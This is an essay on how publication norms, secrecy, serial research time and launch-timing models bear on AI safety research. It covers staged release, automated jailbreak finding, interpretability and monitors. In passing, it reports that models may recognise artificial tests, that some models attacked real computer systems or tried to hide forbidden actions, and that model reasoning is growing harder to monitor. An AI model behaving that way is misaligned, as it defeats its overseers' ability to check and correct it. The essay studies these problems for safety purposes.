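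Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. A stable list of famous papers might mean that the field has found good foundations, and because fields usually age as they grow, the effect of size is hard to isolate. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, also give some evidence that papers have become harder to read. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. But AI models rated the same abstracts about equally readable over time, and the decline in scores began decades before the recent surge in papers.

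Machine learning is an awkward case for Chu and Evans because the field is enormous, yet its capabilities progress quickly. This is probably because many of its results come with a score. If a new training method makes a model better at writing code, a few engineers can confirm it within days and adopt it without reading the other 30,000 submissions. Safety claims seldom come with a score that everyone accepts, so someone has to read the argument and judge whether the experiment measured the right thing. A large volume of papers therefore probably slows safety research more than capability progress.

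### When a computer can check the work

Mathematics provides a test of the toll booth argument because a computer can do some of the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. One expert would need more than two years of full-time work to review each manuscript three times, even if each review took only the two hours that a conference reviewer spends. Careful refereeing of a mathematics paper takes much longer.

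About 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a mathematician or an AI model writes out every step of a proof, and a small trusted program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. A proof that the program accepts contains no sign errors. A reader still has to confirm that the statement at the top matches the original problem, but this usually means reading a few definitions, not the whole argument.

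For these manuscripts, checking sped up along with writing. The other 400 or so still need human readers. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this includes only errors found in the first day.

Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also holds with a proof checker. The checker confirms that a theorem is true but doesn't show which of 372 results matter or what other mathematicians can learn from them, so people still have to absorb the work at their own pace. Most claims about AI safety are harder to check this way. Nobody knows, for example, how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a statement that a program could prove. Conferences are looking for more modest help from AI in reviewing papers. In 2026, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigned its reviewers to work with or without an AI assistant on each paper.

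### Errors that outlive their corrections

Publication speed can affect safety if people rely on a mistake before anyone finds it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) collects cases in which this happened. One concerns a formula that researchers use to study how AI models behave under pressure to please.

A simple way to improve a model's answers is to generate n of them and keep the one that a second model, trained to predict human approval, scores highest. If n is large, the chosen answers drift away from what the model would normally write, and they may exploit flaws in the scoring. An influential 2020 OpenAI paper stated that this drift equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if a model always writes the same answer,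 choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true drift is zero.

By then, other researchers had used the formula in studies of how models exploit such scores. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has rechecked those results. The error may be small in practice, because a model that writes long answers rarely repeats one exactly, but nobody has an incentive to find out.

Corrections also attract little attention. Researchers have cited a 2014 method for representing documents nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. One published critique has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes. The big conferences have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction, and reviewers get only a few weeks to find deep flaws. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want the conferences to review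 and publish refutations in a separate track. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, because researchers have so few places to publish refutations.

NeurIPS has since adopted something close to this. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began as a small community project in 2018, and in 2026 NeurIPS made it an official track for papers that test earlier results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* promises that a careful failure to reproduce a result will count for as much as a confirmation. The track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment and limits it to claims published since 2025, so the 2020 formula and most of the other errors on their list are too old to qualify.

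### The case for publishing quickly

Some safety research loses its value if it appears late. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, describe models that their makers may replace within months. If a team finds in May that no model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a regulator who reads this in December may wrongly assume it is still true. Preprints reduce this problem by shortening the delay.

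Fast publication also exposes mistakes quickly. In early 2018 the ICLR conference accepted a group of papers on defending image-recognition systems against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the system. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine of the defences and posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* within days of the decisions, before the conference had taken place. Seven of the nine had the same weakness, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. Under a slower and more secretive system, engineers might have trusted those defences for years.

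However, publishing a weakness helps only if someone can fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) compare AI with computer security, where researchers customarily publish flaws because software companies can patch them. Society can't protect itself as easily against convincing fake text or automated fraud. Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the research result, and a general rule of openness that works for software may fail for AI.

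Published methods also speed up capability progress everywhere, and nobody can take them back. Google researchers described the transformer, a design for neural networks, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, and nearly every leading language model since has used a version of it. Delaying the paper by a year would have slowed Google's rivals, but also the outside researchers who study how such models work and fail.

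### Journals first, and fewer papers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a slower system in a 2020 blog post, *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. He thought authors who rush to meet a deadline don't have time to check their work, and that important advances often come from people who had time to think. Under his plan, researchers would submit a paper to a journal whenever it was ready, revise it with the reviewers, and publish it once it was sound. Conferences would then choose what to present from the papers journals had accepted.

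Part of Bengio's plan now exists. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, accepts submissions at any time and asks mainly whether the evidence supports the claims, rather than whether the result is exciting. The new reproducibility track follows the plan closely, since TMLR reviews each paper before NeurIPS considers it. But NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 88 papers for its general journal track, 64 of them from TMLR, while its main track accepted 5,290 the year before. Most authors still prefer conferences, which employers know better.

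TMLR is not especially slow. It benefits authors because they can finish a paper before submitting it, and reviewers can ask for another experiment without holding up a conference. Bengio's plan would therefore remove a reason to hurry without imposing a delay.

Other proposals would have researchers publish less. Uta Frith suggested one paper a year. For 2027, ICLR has announced a much looser cap of 20 submissions per author, and the computer vision conference CVPR has announced a cap of 25. These caps will change very little, since fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in ICLR's previous round. ICLR will also restrict authors who have never published at a major conference. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, that rule saved about 4% of reviewing time, and newcomers led 76% of the papers it blocked, although they made up 29% of authors.

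A limit closer to Frith's had more effect. When each lead author in the simulation submitted only their two best papers, reviewing time fell by 24%, but about 6% of the very best papers went unreviewed. The result assumes that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does. Such a limit would not by itself make researchers spend longer on each paper they submit.

Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose that authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, and that only the top 300 or so of every 1,000 get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes slightly more than half the expert hours of the current system and accepts 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. The estimate depends on how well people can judge a paper from its summary, which nobody has measured for machine learning. Authors rejected at the first stage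 would also get no written comments, so they would learn less about how to improve their papers.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations at scale. It planned to release the larger versions in stages while watching for misuse. The second version came out in May, the third in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in November.

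Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying it. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, mocked the press coverage in a post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Others doubted that the delay could work. In August 2019 two recent master's students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They had learned most of what they needed to know from OpenAI's published paper.

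When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release may have prevented misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. During the nine months of the staged release, OpenAI built software to detect GPT-2's writing, which worked about 95% of the time, and outside groups studied how persuasive the text was and how extremists might adapt the model.

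In 2020 OpenAI moved from staged release to offering GPT-3 only through a paid online service, where users could send it text but could not download it. This arrangement makes money and lets a company watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have their own copies. By 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data. It cited both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

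### What to publish and what to withhold

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the long-term effects of secrecy among AI developers. He expected openness to be mostly good in the short run, because ideas are free to share and sharing them lets more people benefit sooner. He was more concerned about how openness would affect competition between developers as AI became very powerful.

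Suppose a developer leads its rivals by six months and needs four months to test a dangerous system. It can finish the tests and still be first. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to two months, the same tests would let a rival overtake it. Openness could therefore make it harder for each developer to be cautious without losing its lead, even if it did not speed up the whole field much. The argument depends on how developers compete, and a later model in which full sharing slows AI companies down supports the opposite conclusion. Openness also makes a single company or government less likely to gain control of a decisive technology, which Bostrom considered an advantage.

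Bostrom distinguished between kinds of information. Sharing safety methods lets every developer use them, including careless ones, and openness about goals helps outsiders judge whom to trust. Leading AI companies now roughly follow this pattern. They publish a good deal of safety research and keep most of their training methods secret, although commercial interest alone would lead them to do much the same.

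Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results was better. They wanted systems that would pursue what people actually want. The technique later made language models far more useful and was an important part of turning GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT. A rule that allowed only safety research to circulate freely would have allowed this paper to circulate too.

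Secrecy also does not last long when many teams work on the same problem. The nuclear physicists who withheld results in 1939 and 1940 belonged to a small community, but thousands of researchers now work on language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its training method. OpenAI's secrecy had lasted about four months, long enough to test one model but too short to finish research that takes years.

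## Why safety research may need calendar time

Hiring more people speeds up some safety work. A hundred testers can try a hundred ways of misusing an AI model in the time that one tester needs for one. Other work needs serial time, which is calendar time that a larger team cannot reduce. For example, a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for it. A four-month lead may therefore be too short for some safety projects, even if their leaders can hire more people.

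### Work that does not divide

Suppose a safety problem takes 6 years of steps that each depend on the one before, followed by 24 person-years of work that any number of people can share. A team of n people then finishes in 6 + 24/n years. Six people take 10 years, 24 people take 7, and no team takes less than 6.

Suppose also that a capability project takes six people the same 10 years, but only 1 of those years is spent on dependent steps and the rest is 54 person-years of divisible work. The table shows how long each project takes as its team grows.

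| People on each project | Safety project (years) | Capability project (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 7 | 3.25 |
| 54 | 6.4 | 2 |

With six people each, the two teams finish together. If funding rises across the whole field and both teams grow to 24, the safety team finishes almost four years after the capability team. Funding safety alone still helps, since a safety team of 24 would finish three years ahead of a capability team of six. But once the capability team has 11 people, it finishes in less than six years, and the safety team can't match that with any amount of funding.

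The example simplifies real research. Capability researchers can run many experiments at once and compare the scores, but some of their work has to happen in sequence, because training a large model takes months and its developers learn from one model before they start the next. Much safety work, such as writing tests or searching for weaknesses, is easy to divide among many people. The example fits best where nobody yet knows how to approach a safety question, because someone has to find a workable method before a large team can divide the work.

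### Early foundations or late work on real systems

In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered which work to do early and which to leave until later. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, and AI was Ord's main example. He thought people see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that it was the wrong kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

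Other work is worth more when done early. An hour spent attracting people to the field might produce a hundred hours of work later, and changing direction helps most before everyone has gone far the wrong way. Ord therefore recommended building up people, money and influence first, and leaving most technical research to later decades. He accepted that long chains of dependent steps were a reason to start some research early, but he was less certain of this factor than of any other, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

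This advice assumed that there were decades to spare. In a survey Ord cited, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Researchers can now study AI agents that do much of a programmer's work, so they have to guess less about what future systems will look like. New recruits also have less time to recruit others. Ord's reasoning therefore favours technical work more strongly today than it did in 2014.

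His Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt gave another reason to do technical work early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra year of work makes a larger difference. If it arrives late, many others will have had time to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1 divided by that total. The value of work aimed at early arrival (S, within 20 years) relative to late arrival (L, in the 50 years after that) is

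v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort people will have put into the problem by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from other researchers. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, and that the total effort would be ten times larger if AI came late. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival.

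In a second model, which assumes that today's work attracts future researchers, work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse this conclusion, so Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for the two cases. People preparing for early arrival would do technical work now, assuming a particular kind of AI if necessary, while those preparing for late arrival would focus on bringing more people into the field. He defined early arrival as within 20 years, a period that ends in 2035.

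Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts far more weight on serial time than Ord does. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares answers researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but say that it helps safety more. Differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that increase safety (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*).

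Soares imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which nobody can speed up. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, is 26 years away, researchers can finish the chains with a year to spare. But if some research completes all 900 divisible person-years and also brings AGI two years closer, each chain will be a year short when AGI arrives, and the field will fail with 99.6% of the work done.

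Soares concludes that most research of this kind does more harm than good, but his conclusion depends on invented numbers. If the chains took 20 years, losing two years would do no harm, and if they took 30, the field would fail even without the loss.

Soares also suspects that safety researchers do not "stack", because talented newcomers tend to start their own line of work instead of advancing someone else's. If so, having four times as many researchers would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, though it could raise the chance of success. Suppose each line of work takes 30 years and has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten lines and 87% with forty, but success takes 30 years in either case.

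### The risk of finishing too late

Funders don't have a known date to plan around, unlike in Soares's example. Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and that safety research is useless unless it finishes first. A programme that takes L years finishes in time with probability 0.9^L, which is 0.73 for a 3-year programme and 0.12 for a 20-year one. The table gives the probabilities for other yearly chances.

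| Yearly chance of arrival | 3-year programme | 10-year programme | 20-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a 20-year programme is a better choice than a three-year programme with the same total cost only if its results would be worth more than six times as much. If the two programmes instead cost the same each year, and the funder stops paying when transformative AI arrives, the expected length of funding is 8.8 years for the long programme and 2.7 years for the short one. The long programme's results would then have to be worth about 19 times as much.

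Some research may pass that test. If short projects can only treat symptoms and solving the underlying problem takes 20 years, a 12% chance of a solution is better than none. Soares's view is close to this. The research may also stay useful after the first transformative systems appear, as long as people still control those systems and are building new ones.

A long programme is easier to justify if it produces something useful along the way. If it delivers a quarter of its value every five years, the funder can expect to receive 32% of the total value instead of 12%. If the two programmes cost the same in total, the long one then has to be worth only 2.3 times as much as the 3-year one. The Kenyan grazing experiment has kept going in much the same way, by producing useful results as it runs.

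Uncertainty about the yearly chance that AI transforms the world also favours long programmes. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when this will happen, and that people preparing for it should spread their work across different possibilities. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. A 20-year programme then finishes in time with probability 0.34, the average of 0.67 (at 2%) and 0.01 (at 20%). A funder who assumed the average yearly chance, 11%, would calculate only 0.10. A funder who plans around a single best guess will therefore support too few long programmes.

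The same formula extends Soares's argument to an unknown arrival date. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, research that brings it two years closer lowers every other programme's chance of finishing in time by 19% in relative terms, whether the programme takes 3 years or 20. To make up for that, the research must shorten the programme by two years. Completing a lot of the work that can be done in parallel is not enough if the steps that must be done in order take as long as before.

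### Studying the models themselves

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that much safety research could not have started earlier because it needed more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of AI systems, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more reliably, align models with human values, understand how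 models work, and test them for longer.

Some of this research cannot start until the model exists, so each new model adds steps that no one could have completed in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company's researchers watch for signs of misbehaviour while a model is training and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. They also have to keep making the tests more realistic, because newer models may detect that a test is artificial when older ones did not.

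If Amodei is right, a year gained late in the development of AI is worth more than one gained early. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* similarly argued that the interval that matters begins when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI and ends when AI becomes strongly superhuman. The commenter thought doubling that interval might improve humanity's prospects by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since outlined laws that would provide some of this time.

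The comparison with bacteria undervalues some early work. The 2017 method of training AI on people's judgements, which Amodei helped invent, began with simulated robots and Atari games and later helped produce ChatGPT. The view that slowing down made little sense until now also suits Amodei, who heads a company that spent those years building larger models. But he is probably right about research on deception and on agents that act for hours without supervision, because earlier models could barely do either.

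### What automated research can shorten

AI systems that do research might shorten even the dependent steps. A model can read an experiment's result as soon as it appears and start the next experiment within minutes, at any hour. Anthropic has had one early success with automated safety testing. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons: by January 2027, it would find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all those outsiders together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system and met the goal on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. Anthropic chose both the goal and the date, so finishing early may partly reflect a cautious target.

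Choosing the next experiment well can save more time than running it quickly. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks typical of the work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt ended after the equivalent of 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or after 120 hours had passed. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. A model that reached an expert's score with half as much computing, counting experiments run one after another, was rated twice as good at choosing experiments.

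The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a given result, but their final scores have continued to double every 14.6 months.

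A gain of this size could greatly shorten serial time. Suppose that experiments take up four of the six years of dependent steps in the earlier safety project. If AI made them 2.3 times as efficient, those four years would shrink to 1.7, and the shortest possible project would take 3.7 years instead of 6. Faster experiments would not shorten the other two years, which researchers might need to work out what to measure or to convince others that a result is sound.

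TasteVal gives each model a fixed problem, so it does not measure how well models choose problems, which Sherburn counts as part of good research judgement. No attempt lasted more than five days, so the tasks cannot show whether a model would keep a research programme on course for years. The tasks also come from ordinary AI development, so capability researchers may benefit from models' research judgement before safety researchers do.

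Models seem weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for safety experiments and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. They kept only pairs on which researchers tended to agree, so the answers were clearer than they often are in practice. A model that agrees with the researchers could also still be wrong, since the researchers may share a mistake.

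This weakness matters most for questions without an agreed score, such as whether a model intends to deceive someone. A team that starts in a poor direction can waste months before anyone notices, and running experiments faster does not correct the direction. For now, automation will probably shorten the dependent steps of capability research more than those of the hardest safety research, which would widen the gap in the first example. This could change quickly if models learn to judge proposals as fast as they learned to choose experiments.

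### The search for a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, weighed a long research programme against urgent needs. The team spent years trying to explain the mechanisms of AI models completely, by breaking each model into understandable parts and describing how they work together.

The work proved harder than researchers had hoped. They first looked for neurons (the simple units that make up a network) that each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 researchers found that they could read concepts from combinations of neurons instead. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems that followed. Methods that had worked on small models failed on real ones, different teams mapped the same model differently, and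 attempts to use the maps, for example to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

Google DeepMind's team changed course first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they were disappointed by slow progress toward complete explanations of how models work, and that more capable models had made it possible to study new questions. They turned to problems where they could measure whether their methods helped.

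Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon be unable to supervise models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Someone therefore needs to inspect what happens inside the models. Anthropic also needs the team to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, because explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking".

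Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have had more success translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this technique, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also continues to do basic science, studying how models think and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations.

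At a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI, the team's decision is easy to defend. An 18-month project finishes in time with probability 0.85, and a ten-year attempt at complete explanation with probability 0.35. For the same total cost, the complete explanation would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much. It might be, because it could show that a model has no harmful plan. A monitor cannot show this, since the plan may take a form that nobody trained it to recognise. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that better interpretability could help engineers set limits on the errors a model might make. *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that with full understanding, engineers might also turn down the parts of a model that produce deception, instead of adjusting its training and hoping that this works. If nobody funds the ten-year attempt, developers may have to keep relying on tools that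 cannot rule out the problems they fail to find.

Some researchers are still pursuing that aim. On 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread its evidence. The essay re-examines a famous neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken the neuron as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata concluded that it detects V shapes. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in a version of GPT-2, and that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

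That would be remarkable progress, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar warning in *I Can See Everything* about Cammarata's estimate of 90% for a newer model, and considers the work important but overhyped. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the Hindustan Times that understanding individual neurons would not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to a harmful plan in combination with others.

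Private investors are paying for some of this work. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The company uses interpretability to make discoveries in biology and to help customers design models, and both can succeed without a complete explanation of any model. If partial explanations sell well, investors will have little reason to fund work on complete ones.

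A patient funder could support work toward the longer aim for $6 million a year, which would pay for twelve researchers at $500,000 each, including their computing. That is 4% of what Goodfire raised in that round. The funder would not have to commit to twenty years at the start. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has warned that a large part of what happens in neural networks may be impossible to observe, in which case no amount of time would produce a complete account. A few years spent testing Cammarata's claims on large models would help show whether Olah is right.

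## When waiting lowers risk and what it costs

A delay gives safety researchers more time, but other dangers continue while they work. Waiting lowers the total risk only if what they learn during the delay reduces risk by more than those dangers add to it.

### Danger from time and danger from change

A town with a store of old explosives faces a small chance each month that they will go off. Moving them to a safer site is also dangerous, but only on the day of the move. The monthly danger is a state hazard, which builds up for as long as the situation lasts. The danger of the move is a step hazard, which comes with the change however long the town waits. Another year of storage adds twelve months of state hazard, and it makes the move safer only if the crew uses the year to learn how to handle explosives.

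Nick Bostrom drew this distinction between state and step hazards for technology in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies it to AI, comparing a state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and a step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed. A deployed AI model poses a state hazard because it may act against its developers' intentions in any month of use. Training a stronger model is a step hazard because nobody yet knows what properties the new model will have.

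For example, suppose a technology has to pass through five levels, with a hazard of 0.002 for each month and 0.04 for each step up. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

| Pace | Hazard from time | Hazard from steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months at each level | 0.06 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 12 months at each level, nothing learned | 0.12 | 0.20 | 27% |
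| 12 months at each level, steps half as dangerous | 0.12 | 0.10 | 20% |

Halving the speed of AI progress raises the risk if nobody learns anything in the extra time. To offset that increase, researchers have to learn enough to make each step 30% safer. If what they learn also makes each month safer, as Gan assumes, then making both the steps and the months 19% safer is enough.

A complete pause avoids step hazard while it lasts, but the steps remain when it ends. Only a permanent halt avoids them altogether, and it leaves the state hazard in place indefinitely.

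### A rule for when to launch

Binder proposed a simple model of this choice in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites it as earlier work on the same question. In the model, someone can launch a powerful technology at any time. A successful launch ends all background dangers, but if the launch fails, everything is lost. Let m be the background danger per year, P the probability that a launch today would fail, and g the yearly rate at which safety research reduces P.

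Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The chance of failure falls at a rate of gP a year. But a background disaster may come first and destroy the chance of success, which is 1 − P, so that loss runs at m(1 − P) a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as gP is larger than m(1 − P). The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

P = m/(m + g)

If P starts at P₀ and falls exponentially, it reaches that level after (1/g) × ln(P₀(m + g)/m) years. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The table uses a background danger of 2.5% a year and a 50% chance that a launch today would fail.

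| Rate of safety progress (g) | Best wait | Chance of failure at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 years | 2% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| 0.08 | 9.3 years | 24% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 8.1 years | 33% | 54% |
| 0.01 | none | 50% | 50% |

Waiting is worthwhile for longest when progress is moderately slow. When progress is very fast, three years of waiting remove nearly all the danger, so waiting longer gains little. When progress is very slow, waiting does more harm than good. At g = 0.01, the first year of delay would cut the chance of failure by about 0.5 percentage points, but background dangers would lower the chance of success by about 1.25 points.

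The last row is a weak argument for haste because it holds the rate of safety progress, g, fixed. If a funder could raise g from 0.01 to 0.2, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 74%. No launch date comes close to that at the slower rate. The rule is therefore a stronger argument for funding safety research than for either hurrying or waiting.

The example measures only the chance of reaching a successful launch. It gives no weight to how well people live before then or how good life is afterwards. It also assumes that only the launch can reduce the background danger.

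The answer depends heavily on whether m measures the danger to a person or to humanity. A yearly danger of 2.5% is roughly the chance that an average person alive today will die in a given year, since people have about 40 years left on average. The yearly chance that humanity will die out is much smaller. If m is 0.1% and g is 0.1, the rule allows a launch only when the chance of failure has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years if it starts at 50%. With m at 2.5% and the same g and starting point, the rule allows a launch after nine years, when the chance of failure is 20%.

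Better safety methods can therefore backfire if the people who control a launch care mainly about themselves. A government that sees a 5% chance each year of losing a war might set m at 5%. With g at 0.1, it would launch once the chance of failure fell below 33%. If a published safety technique cut that chance from 50% to 30%, this government would launch at once, even though the risk would still be thirty times the limit the rule sets for humanity as a whole.

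### The case for people now alive

Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people alive today, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

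His simplest calculation offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it works, it cures ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

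(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be 33%.

The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting, so it is also not a recommendation to accept such a risk today. When Bostrom allows for delay, his formula is the rule above with a small correction, because people also value the years they live before the launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 20% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait about 7 years when it is 50%, and about 10 years when it is 95%.

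Several refinements move these dates without changing the general pattern. Giving less weight to the distant future lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 7-year wait grows by about six months. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, the best date comes sooner. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and allowing for that caution also lengthens the wait.

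The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the simple rule, with an initial risk of 50% and g at 0.2, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait 2 years, and someone with 60 years left more than 9. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should lean towards an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

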